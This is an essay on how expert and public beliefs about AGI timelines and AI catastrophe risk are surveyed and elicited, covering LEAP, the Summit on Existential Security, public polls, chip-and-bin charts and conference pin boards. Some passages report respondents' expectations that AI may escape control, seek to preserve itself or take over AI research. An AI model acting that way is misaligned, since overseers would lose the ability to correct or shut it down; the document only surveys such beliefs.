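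Prior interest in AI risk is the characteristic most likely to cause problems. Involvement in effective altruism, a movement about doing the most good that treats AI risk as one of its main causes, is a rough sign of that interest. In the XPT, 42% of the domain experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. So the two groups that disagreed about extinction differed in social circle as well as in expertise.

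Whether non-experts are already interested in AI can also affect which group expects faster progress. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* cites a study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, and the median non-expert by 2039. In LEAP's surveys, the public usually expects less progress than the experts do. The studies use different definitions, but they also sampled different kinds of non-experts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Walsh's non-experts had already shown an interest in AI, and the views of such people are a poor indication of what the public thinks.

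### LEAP's panel

For LEAP, the institute sought the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. It drew up lists of highly cited computer scientists and researchers with top-rated conference papers, leading economists, people who had contributed to the most advanced models or worked at well-funded AI companies, and research staff at policy organisations. It also invited people from TIME magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others.

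By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Of the industry group, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute pays each expert $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each one, far more effort than most polls get. The number of experts who finished still fell by 23% between the first survey and the second.

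Take-up varied widely between groups. Of 67 superforecasters invited, 60 took part. Of the 881 policy specialists on the institute's lists, 96 joined. People from industry, who have the best view of unreleased systems, were the hardest to recruit, with only 57 of the 1,640 on the lists joining. The industry group reached 76 partly because the institute reclassified people by their current employer.

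The institute compared the experts who answered the first survey with the group they were meant to represent. The two groups had similar experience and, among the top computer scientists, similar numbers of citations. But 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the target group, and only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18%. The institute defined ties broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or whose employer has received money linked to the movement.

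To correct such imbalances, the institute weights the answers. If ties to effective altruism were the only imbalance, each respondent with such ties would count as half a person (14/28) and each of the others as about 1.2 people (86/72). Because the institute also has to balance other characteristics, including age, gender, continent and education, it uses a method called raking. It adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until the sample is close to the target on all of them. After weighting, 12% of the sample had ties to effective altruism and 16% worked at a leading laboratory.

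Weighting made no meaningful difference to the results, which is good evidence that the surplus of effective altruists did not drive LEAP's early findings. But those findings came from surveys about AI's progress, adoption and effects, and ties to effective altruism probably influence answers about mass death more. Weighting also assumes that the laboratory staff who joined think like the many who didn't, and nobody has been able to check this.

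The experts' answers differed surprisingly little by field. The Forecasting Research Institute compared every pair of expert groups on every question where one answer clearly implied faster progress. Of these 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The results don't support the popular idea that economists are sceptics and company staff are enthusiasts, at least among the company staff who agreed to take part. Most of the groups had fewer than 80 people, so the institute could easily have missed modest differences.

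LEAP's public sample had about 1,400 members at launch. Most had taken part in the institute's earlier projects on CloudResearch Connect, an online platform for paid research participants. The institute chose people who had stayed engaged through projects lasting several weeks. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school, because the sample had too few of both. It weights the answers to match the US population by age, gender, race and ethnicity, household income, education and party.

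None of those characteristics captures how people feel about AI or how much they use it. A comparison with another survey suggests that this matters. In LEAP's April and May 2026 survey, 42% of the Forecasting Research Institute's public sample expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over 20 years. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,320 adults from a probability-based panel, whose members are selected at random rather than volunteering, about the next 10 years, and only 18% expected a positive effect.

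The different periods may account for part of the gap. In the Annenberg survey, 35% of respondents chose a middle option, that good and bad effects would be equal. Heavy AI users in that survey were more favourable than others, but only 29% of them expected a positive effect. LEAP's public respondents probably include unusually many people who are comfortable with technology, so their answers may well be more optimistic than those of Americans as a whole.

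### LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its panel about AI catastrophe, which it defines as killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, or over 800 million people at today's population. The experts answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only an assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people, even at physical tasks.

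The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The figures are 1% and 5% for 2050, and 0.08% and 1% for 2030. Experts gave higher estimates for rapid progress because they thought it would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller accidents to prompt protective rules first.

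Both figures are conditional forecasts, so neither is the median expert's overall estimate of the risk. An expert who gives both forecasts, thinks rapid progress is 25% likely and treats every other outcome as slow would put the overall risk at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If the expert thought rapid progress was 75% likely, the overall risk would be 8%. The speed of progress may not account for all of the fivefold difference between the forecasts. An expert may assume that governments in the rapid-progress world have chosen not to regulate, and give it a higher risk partly for that reason.

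The institute also asked about catastrophes on this scale from any cause. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid. The institute then calculated the ratio of AI risk to total risk for each expert, and the median ratio was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Some experts argued that AI will be so involved in everything that nearly all disasters will involve it, while others thought the dangers that don't involve AI were also large.

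A separate question concerned a much smaller "harm event", in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. People most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Experts and superforecasters both saw an even chance that the event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035. This implies an overall chance of a harm event by 2035 of about 31% for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters.

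A person can consistently give 62% to the harm event and 5% to a catastrophe, because a single airliner crash could cause 50 deaths, whereas the catastrophe requires at least 800 million. Which group appears more worried depends on the question. In the XPT, superforecasters were much less worried than AI experts about extinction, yet in LEAP they gave the harm event a higher probability than the experts did.

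The public's 35% seems odd, since the public was less likely than the experts to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country. Slower expected progress may explain it. In the launch results, the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of cases, and people who expect AI to do less will also expect it to do less damage. The public's pessimism may instead reflect losses that don't amount to a single event, such as the weakening of personal relationships, which 67% of the public expected.

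### People who work on existential risk

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In February 2026, its organisers surveyed attendees beforehand and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. The median answer was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and the mean was 34%. Half the answers were between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

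The question didn't mention AI. Given the audience, most people surely had AI in mind, but one attendee said most of their probability came from other effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Attendees also disagreed about the word "disempowerment". One refused to apply it to a future in which human preferences keep a major influence, even if today's kind of human is gone. Another put extinction alone below 10% and assigned much more to disempowerment, which they thought might not be a bad outcome. A single median hides these differences in what people were estimating.

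The median attendee gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers adopt it. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. In the 2023 ESPAI, by one reader's estimate from its charts, the middle half of researchers' dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The definitions differ, but people who attend the same meetings and read the same essays are likely to have more similar timelines than authors picked from conference proceedings.

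One critic of the survey said such an exercise can become an echo chamber. Organisers invite people partly because they share a set of ideas, ask them to read memos by central figures who hold those ideas, poll them, and then report that the leaders of the field agree. He guessed that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He also pointed out that several of the recommended memos urged more attention to the risk of people using AI to seize power, and that attendees wanted extra resources for this cause more than for any other, with 43 of the 59 asking for more.

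An organiser agreed that the meeting drew on one part of the field but thought the reading had little influence. Soon after the start, attendees' votes decided which memos appeared at the top, and some of the organisers' recommendations did poorly. Many people had thought about these questions for a long time, and the organiser believed, without the full data, that many had answered before reading the memos or seeing the whole agenda.

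The reply deals reasonably well with the criticism about the memos, although the organisers could settle it by comparing survey answers given before and after the memos appeared. It doesn't address the criticism about invitations, which matters more for the 25% and 2033 figures. People who think AGI is a century away seldom spend their careers preparing for it, and those who worry mainly about the harm AI does today often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. A second critic objected that a meeting of this size includes many people who aren't leaders, so its median doesn't represent the field's most influential thinkers either. The survey is useful evidence of what one well-connected group believes, and the organisers warned that the sample was self-selected.

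### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

One defence of the Summit's figures is that its attendees are worried because they know more. Field, then a fellow of ERA, a research programme in Cambridge, tested a similar idea. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds came from academics and only about ten from safety researchers, most of whom had been through ERA.

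Field asked respondents whether they agreed with nine statements rather than asking for probabilities, so his survey gives no median estimate of risk. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since people can exaggerate a risk that still deserves concern, but a reporter could make researchers look alarmed by quoting only the first figure or dismissive by quoting only the second.

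The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. These points of disagreement are promising candidates for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute. A correlation can't confirm that they are cruxes, because people may first decide how worried they are and then accept the statements that fit.

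Field also asked how well people knew certain terms from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that capable agents will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

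Field concludes that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. His evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Much of the correlation may come from the few safety researchers, who know the terms and worry a great deal. People who already worry also have more reason to read about safety, so the worry may come first.

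Field's survey included an experiment that could have helped distinguish between these explanations. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings: three warnings about advanced technology and an ordinary magazine article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, the readings might have had a clearer effect. But only 87 people reached the final part, about 22 for each reading, and a few minutes with an excerpt teaches people little about the subject. It remains unclear which explanation is right and how much extra weight the specialists' estimates deserve.

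### What the public expects

The best recent polls of the public don't produce a median year for AGI. LEAP's closest question was when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Completing these tasks is a much lower bar than AGI, but the public's later date fits its general expectation of slower progress.

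A survey may not produce a median year if most respondents think the event will never happen. For the Swedish survey in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults and received 1,026 completed questionnaires between June and October 2024, a response rate of 25%. They first asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do every type of job as well as humans, and then when. Only 28.4% said it would happen. Most respondents answered "never", so the median answer was not a year. Those who did expect it mostly placed it more than 20 years away.

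Slightly more of the Swedes, 33.9%, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. Some people therefore expected uncontrollable superintelligence but not machines that can do every job. They might have been thinking of a system that can outwit its makers but can't nurse a patient, or they might have answered each question on instinct without connecting the two. A YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in the United States in October 2025, reported by Android Central (2025), found similar doubt about machines, with 61% thinking it somewhat or very likely that AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence.

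The most recent large poll on extinction comes from The Argument, an American magazine, which surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Almost everyone who thought extinction likely did not rank AI as a top issue, and this group made up 25% of all voters.

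Jain calls this not caring, but a voter may also think extinction is centuries away, doubt that any politician can prevent it, or have said "likely" without much conviction. Two older surveys of US adults show how loosely people hold such answers. When researchers offered verbal options, an estimated 66% chose "not at all likely" for extinction from AI. When the same team later asked for a percentage chance by 2100, the median was 15% and the mean 26%. Few people who truly thought an event "not at all likely" would give it a 15% chance.

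The choice of panel also matters when polling the public. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country over ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. An online poll that reaches too many heavy users will therefore make the public look less worried than it is, unless the pollster weights for AI use. That correction is needed whether using AI reassures people or people who dislike AI avoid it.

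### The figures side by side

The table lists the main results, with ESPAI's for reference. LEAP's sample sizes are from its launch, and the number of people who answered each later question differs somewhat.

| Group | Date | Sample | Exact outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 339 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
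| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 339 | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 339 | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by end of 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP superforecasters | May–June 2026 | 60 | The same harm event | 70% |
| LEAP public (US) | May–June 2026 | About 1,400 | The same harm event | 35% |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
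| ESPAI researchers | December 2024 | 1,580 in whole survey | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 10% |
| US registered voters | May–June 2026 | 3,008 | Extinction because of AI | None; 27% call it likely |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 339 | Most panellists agree AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | 2050 |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | 59 | AI can automate over 90% of 2025 job roles | 2033 |
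| ESPAI researchers | December 2024 | 1,580 in whole survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Swedish adults | June–October 2024 | 1,026 | Machines can do all types of jobs as well as humans | Never; 28.4% expect it |

Only the three rows on the harm event compare different groups on the same question at the same time. The two rows on catastrophe compare the same experts under different assumptions. Both can be compared with other LEAP answers but not with the Summit's 25%, because LEAP defines catastrophe by deaths and the Summit by extinction or permanent disempowerment. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity and left the rest in control would meet only LEAP's definition.

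The Summit and ESPAI rows on extinction are close enough in meaning to compare cautiously. ESPAI's question has no deadline, which should raise its figure, while the Summit's covers every cause of extinction, which should raise the Summit's. The attendees' median was two and a half times as high, and how they came to attend seems a more likely explanation than either difference between the questions. The voters' 27% is a share of people, not a probability, so it can't be compared with the attendees' 25% or any other median in the table.

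The 17-year gap between the Summit's and LEAP's AGI dates is also hard to explain by their definitions. The Summit's definition includes physical work, and one attendee said their dates would have been one to three years earlier if it had left robots out. LEAP's definition excludes physical work but requires success in every other occupation. LEAP's date is also conditional, and the gap would be wider without the condition.

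## Recording beliefs on charts, boards and maps

An expert who draws her AGI timeline, or distributes counters along it, shows the full spread of her belief, not only the median. Drawing also makes contradictions easier to notice, because conflicting statements appear side by side on a chart but may be pages apart in a questionnaire. Two people who have each drawn a curve can also point to where the curves differ and argue about that.

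How well such a drawing measures people's beliefs depends mostly on whether they could see each other's answers. Someone who adds a pin to a crowded board has already seen other people's answers and may be influenced by them, unlike someone who fills in a chart alone.

### Twenty chips on a timeline

The roulette method, also called chips and bins, predates its use for AGI. *Proposal for a Five-Step Method to Elicit Expert Judgment* describes a version in which the expert distributes 20 chips, each worth 5% of probability, among equal bins, and the organiser fits a curve to the piles. The UK government's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* covers the method alongside techniques in which experts answer with numbers. In one of these, bisection, the expert names the value that splits her probability in half, then splits each half the same way.

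Suppose an economist in late 2026 places her chips for the arrival of AGI like this.

| Bin | Chips | Chance by end of bin | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–30 | 4 | 20% | 4% |
| 2031–35 | 5 | 45% | 5% |
| 2036–45 | 5 | 70% | 2.5% |
| 2046–60 | 3 | 85% | 1% |
| 2061–2100 | 2 | 95% | 0.25% |
| Later or never | 1 | | |

Her median is the date with ten chips on each side. Nine chips lie before the end of 2035, so the median is one chip into the next bin, which holds five. If those five are spread evenly over the bin's ten years, each covers two years, and her median falls at the end of 2037, or about 2038. Her lower quartile is one chip into the 2031–35 bin, at about 2032, and her upper quartile is one chip into the three that cover 2046–60, at about 2051.

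Unlike the standard method, the example uses bins of different widths. The piles for 2031–35 and 2036–45 are equally tall, so someone glancing at them would miss that the economist thinks AGI is twice as likely to arrive in any one year of the earlier bin as in any one year of the later bin. Bins of equal width avoid this problem, but covering 2026 to 2100 in five-year steps takes 15 of them, and most would stay empty.

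A person who doubts that AGI will ever come can put, say, 12 of her 20 chips in the last bin, "later or never", instead of inventing a year as she might have to in an AI Impacts survey.

Five percent is too coarse a unit for questions about catastrophe. An expert who shares the LEAP median of 2% for slow progress would have to choose between 0% and 5%. An organiser could hand out 100 chips worth 1% each, but recording LEAP's 0.08% for 2030 would take too many chips to be practical. A scale marked 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on could record it, although switching to odds may change the answers, as it seems to have done when the public was asked about extinction.

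The choice of bins may also influence people's answers. If an organiser gives each of the next ten years its own bin and divides everything after 2036 into only three, a respondent without firm views may put a chip or two in each bin and end up with an early timeline. Randomly giving half the respondents a different set of bins would show how large this effect is.

*A web-based tool for eliciting probability distributions from experts* (Morris, Oakley and Crowe, 2014) presents MATCH, an online tool that accepts chips, quartiles and other judgements. Users can watch the fitted curve change as they change their judgements, a feature that the statistician O'Hagan singles out for praise in *SHELF*. This matters for AGI because many standard curves cannot represent "never". Software that fits one to the economist's chips will turn her last chip into a date in the 22nd century or later without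 warning her, but she can object if she sees the curve.

O'Hagan helped to develop SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a set of procedures for expert workshops. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) describes placing chips as one of the methods for individual judgements. The group then uses a different method, based on probabilities, to agree on a joint judgement. This order makes sense because an expert who has placed her chips has a record of what she thought before the others spoke.

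### Whether drawing improves an estimate

Researchers can test whether the chips faithfully record what a person believes, and whether placing them makes that belief more accurate. According to the *Proposal for a Five-Step Method*, two research teams have validated the roulette method in face-to-face sessions. But most studies of its validity have used only neat and complete results, which organisers do not always get in practice.

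Accuracy is harder to test, because experts who disagree usually know different things. *Supplementary material 2*, an experimental design in the journals library of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, avoids this problem by giving every participant the same simulated observations. Half the participants then use chips to describe what they have learned, and half use bisection. Differences between participants must therefore come from their skill at turning observations into probabilities. The experimenters know what the data imply, so they can also see whose answers are closest.

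Such a test can compare drawing methods in general, but it can't show which works best for AGI timelines, because estimating those depends on weighing arguments. A person might be good at using chips to summarise data on a hundred simulated patients and still not know how to weigh a claim about scaling language models.

### Drawing timelines in public

In August 2020, three users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, asked others to draw their AGI timelines and post them. Alex Irpan, an AI researcher, had just published two curves showing his views in 2015 and 2020. The forum's users drew theirs with Elicit, which was then a tool for drawing probability distributions, made by the research organisation Ought. Participants entered several intervals of years and the probability they gave each one, and Elicit drew a curve. For "extra credit", they could add the curve of someone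 they disagreed with and guess at the reason for the disagreement.

In *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, the organisers describe their hypothesis that visualising and comparing timelines could generate better predictions. Fourteen users shared a timeline. The thread had no comparison group or outcome to check, so it couldn't test the hypothesis, but it showed what people wanted to compare. One participant noted that his probability was spread over many more years than was usual on the forum, a difference that a list of medians would have hidden.

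The organisers also found that participants had been forecasting different events. One definition of AGI allowed for some direct training and supervision, while another required a system to match any human at everything, from available data alone, without feedback and at no marginal cost. Two curves on the same axes look comparable even when they represent forecasts of different events, so the definition needs to appear on the chart.

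*Forecasting Thread: AI Timelines* (2020) includes a combined curve with a median of 20 June 2047. Forecasts with more votes from readers counted for more, so the date partly reflects which posts the forum liked. The exact day is meaningless with so few participants. Their answers weren't independent, because later participants could read the earlier posts. One contributor to *Forecasting Thread: Existential Risk* said that he had drawn to some extent on the timelines thread for his own forecast, and urged readers to give that forecast very little weight. Treating the two threads as separate evidence would therefore count some of the same opinions twice.

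### Charts that cover a whole argument

A timeline answers one question, but people who disagree about AI catastrophe usually disagree about several. In November 2020 a LessWrong user posted a page of key questions on which readers could click to mark a probability. The questions included the chance that AGI will cause an existential catastrophe, the chance that the world economy will speed up gradually first, and the chance of catastrophe in each case, with and without the gradual speed-up. As one reader pointed out, any three of these answers determine the fourth. For a person who thinks a gradual speed-up has probability g,

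P(catastrophe) = g × P(catastrophe if gradual) + (1 − g) × P(catastrophe if not gradual).

One reader's instinct for the last of four linked probabilities was 41%, but his other three answers implied 47.6%, so he decided to enter the calculated figure. Another reader replied that he should instead adjust all four until they fit together and each still seemed reasonable, since the last question was last only because of the order on the page. The second reader is right, and an organiser can make this easier by putting linked questions next to each other and letting people change earlier answers.

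The same page led to a useful argument about estimates that were consistent but hard to explain. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave existential catastrophe from AGI a 53% chance, rising to 93% if the existing community of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, stopped work. A reader worked out that Kokotajlo was therefore giving this small community a 43% chance (40/93) of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, and the world only a 7% chance of being safe without it. Kokotajlo replied that he had made the judgements quickly and might have made a mistake. On reflection he kept the 7%, but conceded that he might be too optimistic about the community. Another participant realised from the discussion that he had misread the question, and lowered his estimate.

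In 2023 Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment, designed a chart template called AI Views Snapshots. He thought online arguments about AI risk had become quarrels over which tribe a person belonged to, and he wanted people to state claims and probabilities instead. The chart has about a dozen statements. Some are about whether "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, will exist by 2035 or 2100. Others are about whether AI will disempower humanity, whether governments will handle the risk reasonably, and whether it would be a huge tragedy never to build STEM+ AI.

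Respondents mark their own probability for each statement and the probabilities they think a reasonable and informed person could hold. Few surveys ask for the second. It matters because two people who answer 1% and 30% may each regard the other's answer as reasonable, or may each think the other is not worth listening to.

Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, posted a completed chart that seemed to contradict itself. Tang put the chance of STEM+ AI existing by 2035 at about 99% and the chance of it existing by 2100 at about 1%. A reader asked about this and learned that Tang expected human scientists to improve so much by 2100 that AI would no longer be better than they were. Tang had read "exist by 2100" as "exist in 2100". A computer check for contradictions would have rejected the chart, but asking about it revealed an unusual view of the future and a flaw in the wording. Another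 reader compared Tang's chart with his own and decided that their biggest disagreement was over whether researchers and governments would act in time, so the two discussed that instead of timelines.

Bensinger posted his own completed chart as an example, but put it behind a link and warned readers not to open it first if they wanted their answers to be less anchored. This is easy to do and makes the later answers more believable. The image also had practical faults, and one reader who was zoomed in on a phone missed the key that explained the colours.

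A map built in 2026 also calculates the result. It came from "Assumptions of the Doom Debate", a project led by Sean Herrington at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. The user picks an outcome, such as existential catastrophe, and a period, such as 30 years. The first branch separates worlds in which AI makes the outcome more likely from worlds in which it doesn't. Further branches divide worlds by whether most of the danger comes from one AI system or several, whether a single dangerous system understands the danger, and whether it expects the disaster it causes.

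For example, a user who gives an 80% chance to the first kind of world, and thinks catastrophe has a 10% chance there and a 2% chance otherwise, gets an overall figure of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%. She can then see that her total is more sensitive to the 10% than to the 2%, since raising the first by one point adds 0.8 points and raising the second by one point adds 0.2.

The tool also compares two people to look for cruxes. In the designers' example, A and B disagree about how dangerous a world with several powerful AI systems would be, with one saying 10% and the other 15%. If A adopts B's figure, A's total moves 2.2 points closer to B's. If B adopts A's, B's total moves 2.4 points. Dividing each shift by the five-point gap gives the probability each person assigns to such a world. A's is 44% and B's is 48%, so they nearly agree on how likely it is. The designers also noticed that agreement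 on one question can push two totals further apart. If A is more pessimistic than B about everything except one branch, adopting B's view of that branch will make A even more pessimistic.

The map's designers had given little thought to an AI system that means well and causes a catastrophe by mistake. Drawing a branch for this scenario led them to consider it significantly more likely. They may have overlooked a real risk, but splitting a risk into many routes can also raise the total estimate by making each route easier to imagine. We can't tell from the map which explanation is right.

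Readers criticised the choice of branches. Several thought it irrelevant whether the AI knows that a catastrophe is possible, and wanted questions about how fast AI will improve or whether governments will agree to a ban. The project replied that some parts of any shared structure will mean nothing to some people. This limits the tool, because a person whose probability depends on a treaty has nowhere to record that on the basic map, and the tool may report a crux that isn't hers. The site also has preset "worldviews" for well-known people, which an AI system estimated from their public statements. The site says that none of them has endorsed these, but a screenshot can easily omit that warning. The estimates should not be quoted as those people's forecasts.

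### The pin boards at The Curve

People usually fill in a snapshot or a map alone, even if they publish it afterwards. At The Curve, an AI conference held in Berkeley, California, on 3–5 October 2025, attendees answered in front of each other. According to the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025), the organisers wanted a curated group with diverse viewpoints, including AI company staff, officials, academics and journalists. The writer Pariser, in *What I Saw Around The Curve*, put attendance at about 350.

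One board showed the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (the technology of a decade), electricity at 8 (the technology of a century), agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. Attendees stuck pins where they thought AI belonged. Of the dozens of pins, most were at 10, fewer were at 9, and one was in the high 8s.

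The person who set up the board placed the lone pin at 8 as an example. He explained this on LessWrong after the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published an account that treated it as a vote. He had placed three starter pins, at 8, 9 and 10, to show people that they could add their own, and the pins at 8 and 9 did not represent anyone's opinion. He had wrongly guessed that some attendees would choose low levels, but none put AI as low as 8. A year later, Mowshowitz's *The Curve Bends You* still reported "one high 8" for 2025. The board also had a patch illustrating what most Americans think, which anyone looking at a photograph could mistake for another answer.

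Other boards asked when certain things would happen. Zvi found the photograph hard to read and gave approximate medians.

| Event | Approximate median, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| First one-person company worth $1 billion | 2026 |
| AI writes 90% of code | 2028 |
| AI can do 90% of remote work more cheaply than people | 2031 |
| AI makes a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | 2032 |
| First year of economic growth above 10% | 2038, with three votes for never |
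| Most cars on American roads have no human driver | 2041 |

The pins on these boards clearly bunched together, which may mean that the attendees agreed or that they looked at the existing pins before placing theirs. Suppose that, of 60 people, 15 firmly believe the answer is 2030, 15 firmly believe it is 2040, and 30 have no firm view. If the first few pins happen to be at 2030 and the undecided people follow them, the board ends up with 45 pins at 2030 and 15 at 2040. This looks like a three-to-one majority, even though the people with firm views are evenly split. The starter pins on these boards were people's real opinions, including the organiser's, but they would influence undecided people just as strongly as invented ones.

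### A pin and a distribution

The Forecasting Research Institute used the same scale for LEAP, whose members answered privately. In April and May 2026 it asked them to divide 100% among the levels that AI's impact might reach by 2040. The average expert gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9, 11% to level 10 and the remaining 30% to lower levels. The institute reported that superforecasters gave almost the same answers (34%, 23% and 8.5%), while the public expected a smaller impact.

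The gap between the experts' 11% at level 10 and the large number of pins there doesn't show how far apart the two groups are, because each pin marks only one level. If every LEAP expert held the average view and had one pin to place, every pin would go to level 8, and the board would not show that each expert saw a 35% chance of a higher level.

A pin is also ambiguous. An attendee who gives level 10 a 40% chance and levels 8 and 9 a 30% chance each could put her pin at 10, the most likely level, or at 9, her median.

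The level to which each person gave the highest probability is the closest equivalent to a pin in LEAP's data. For 53% of the experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026, that was level 8. No attendee at The Curve chose level 8. So even on this fairer comparison, the conference attendees expected much more from AI than LEAP's experts did. Part of the gap may come from the date, since LEAP asked about 2040 and a pin could refer to any time. A person who expects AI to rival the rise of humans by 2070 could answer 8 to LEAP and 10 at The Curve.

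### The boards of October 2026

At The Curve on 2–4 October 2026, the organisers put up the Technological Richter Scale again. Zvi reports at least five pins in the high 8s and many more at 9 than the year before. With pins above 10 counted as 10, the average fell by 0.23. He calls this "substantial backsliding", given how much AI had advanced.

LEAP's results moved the other way. The institute had first asked its question in the summer of 2025, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The institute could also track individual answers, and found that 15% of these panellists had raised their forecast and 11% had lowered it by more than one level.

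Nobody can do this with The Curve's pins. Some attendees may have lowered their opinion of AI, or the 2026 conference may have attracted people who had always put it at 9. Zvi remarks that the more senior people such a conference invites tend to know less about the state of AI. A change in who came could easily produce a fall of 0.23 without anyone changing their mind. LEAP's rise is much better evidence of how opinion moved over the year, at least among its panellists.

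The figure of 0.23 may also be inaccurate, because Zvi got it by having an AI model compare photographs of the two boards. The model at first counted pins that were probably spares, left on the board for people to use, and the fall was smaller once he removed them from the count. If the two invented pins from 2025 are still included, they lower that year's average, and the true fall is slightly larger.

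Another 2026 board asked when AI will train a better successor on its own. Most attendees expected this within two years, and many within six months. Similarly, Pariser (2026) reports in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* that most people he spoke to thought AI systems would begin to take over AI research in three to six months unless something changed. Zvi finds such dates hard to reconcile with a pin at 9. But the pins were anonymous, so the people who expected a successor within months may not be the ones who chose 9. A private chart with both questions on it would have shown whether anyone held both views.

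On another board, attendees marked what kind of future they expected. Their answers varied widely, and many chose a future in which AI remains a "normal technology". Zvi concludes from this that many are in denial, but that doesn't follow if each person had only one pin. An attendee who gave normal technology a 45% chance, human extinction 30% and utopia 25% would put her pin on normal technology, even though she took the risk of extinction seriously.

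### Making a board worth counting

None of this matters much if the board is only meant to start conversations. People at a conference can see that someone has put driverless cars in 2060 and ask who did it and why. The organiser should state that purpose on the board so that nobody reports the pins as survey results.

If the organiser also wants data, attendees should write down their answers before they see anyone else's. Each could get a numbered card at registration, fill it in and drop it in a box, and the organiser could then pin up all the answers at once. Undecided attendees couldn't copy anyone, and the board would need no starter pins. To show people how the board works, the organiser could place a technology whose level is already on the scale, such as electricity, and remove it before the board opens.

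Numbered cards also stop people voting twice and let the organiser count how many were handed out and how many came back. That count matters because probably only a minority answered in 2025, when there were dozens of pins and about 350 attendees, and the people who choose to rank AI on a board may be those most impressed by it. Putting the same number on all of a person's cards lets the organiser compare her answers across boards without learning her name, which suits a conference where attendees can't quote each other by name. If attendees keep their numbers for the next year, the organiser can also tell whether people changed their minds or different people came.

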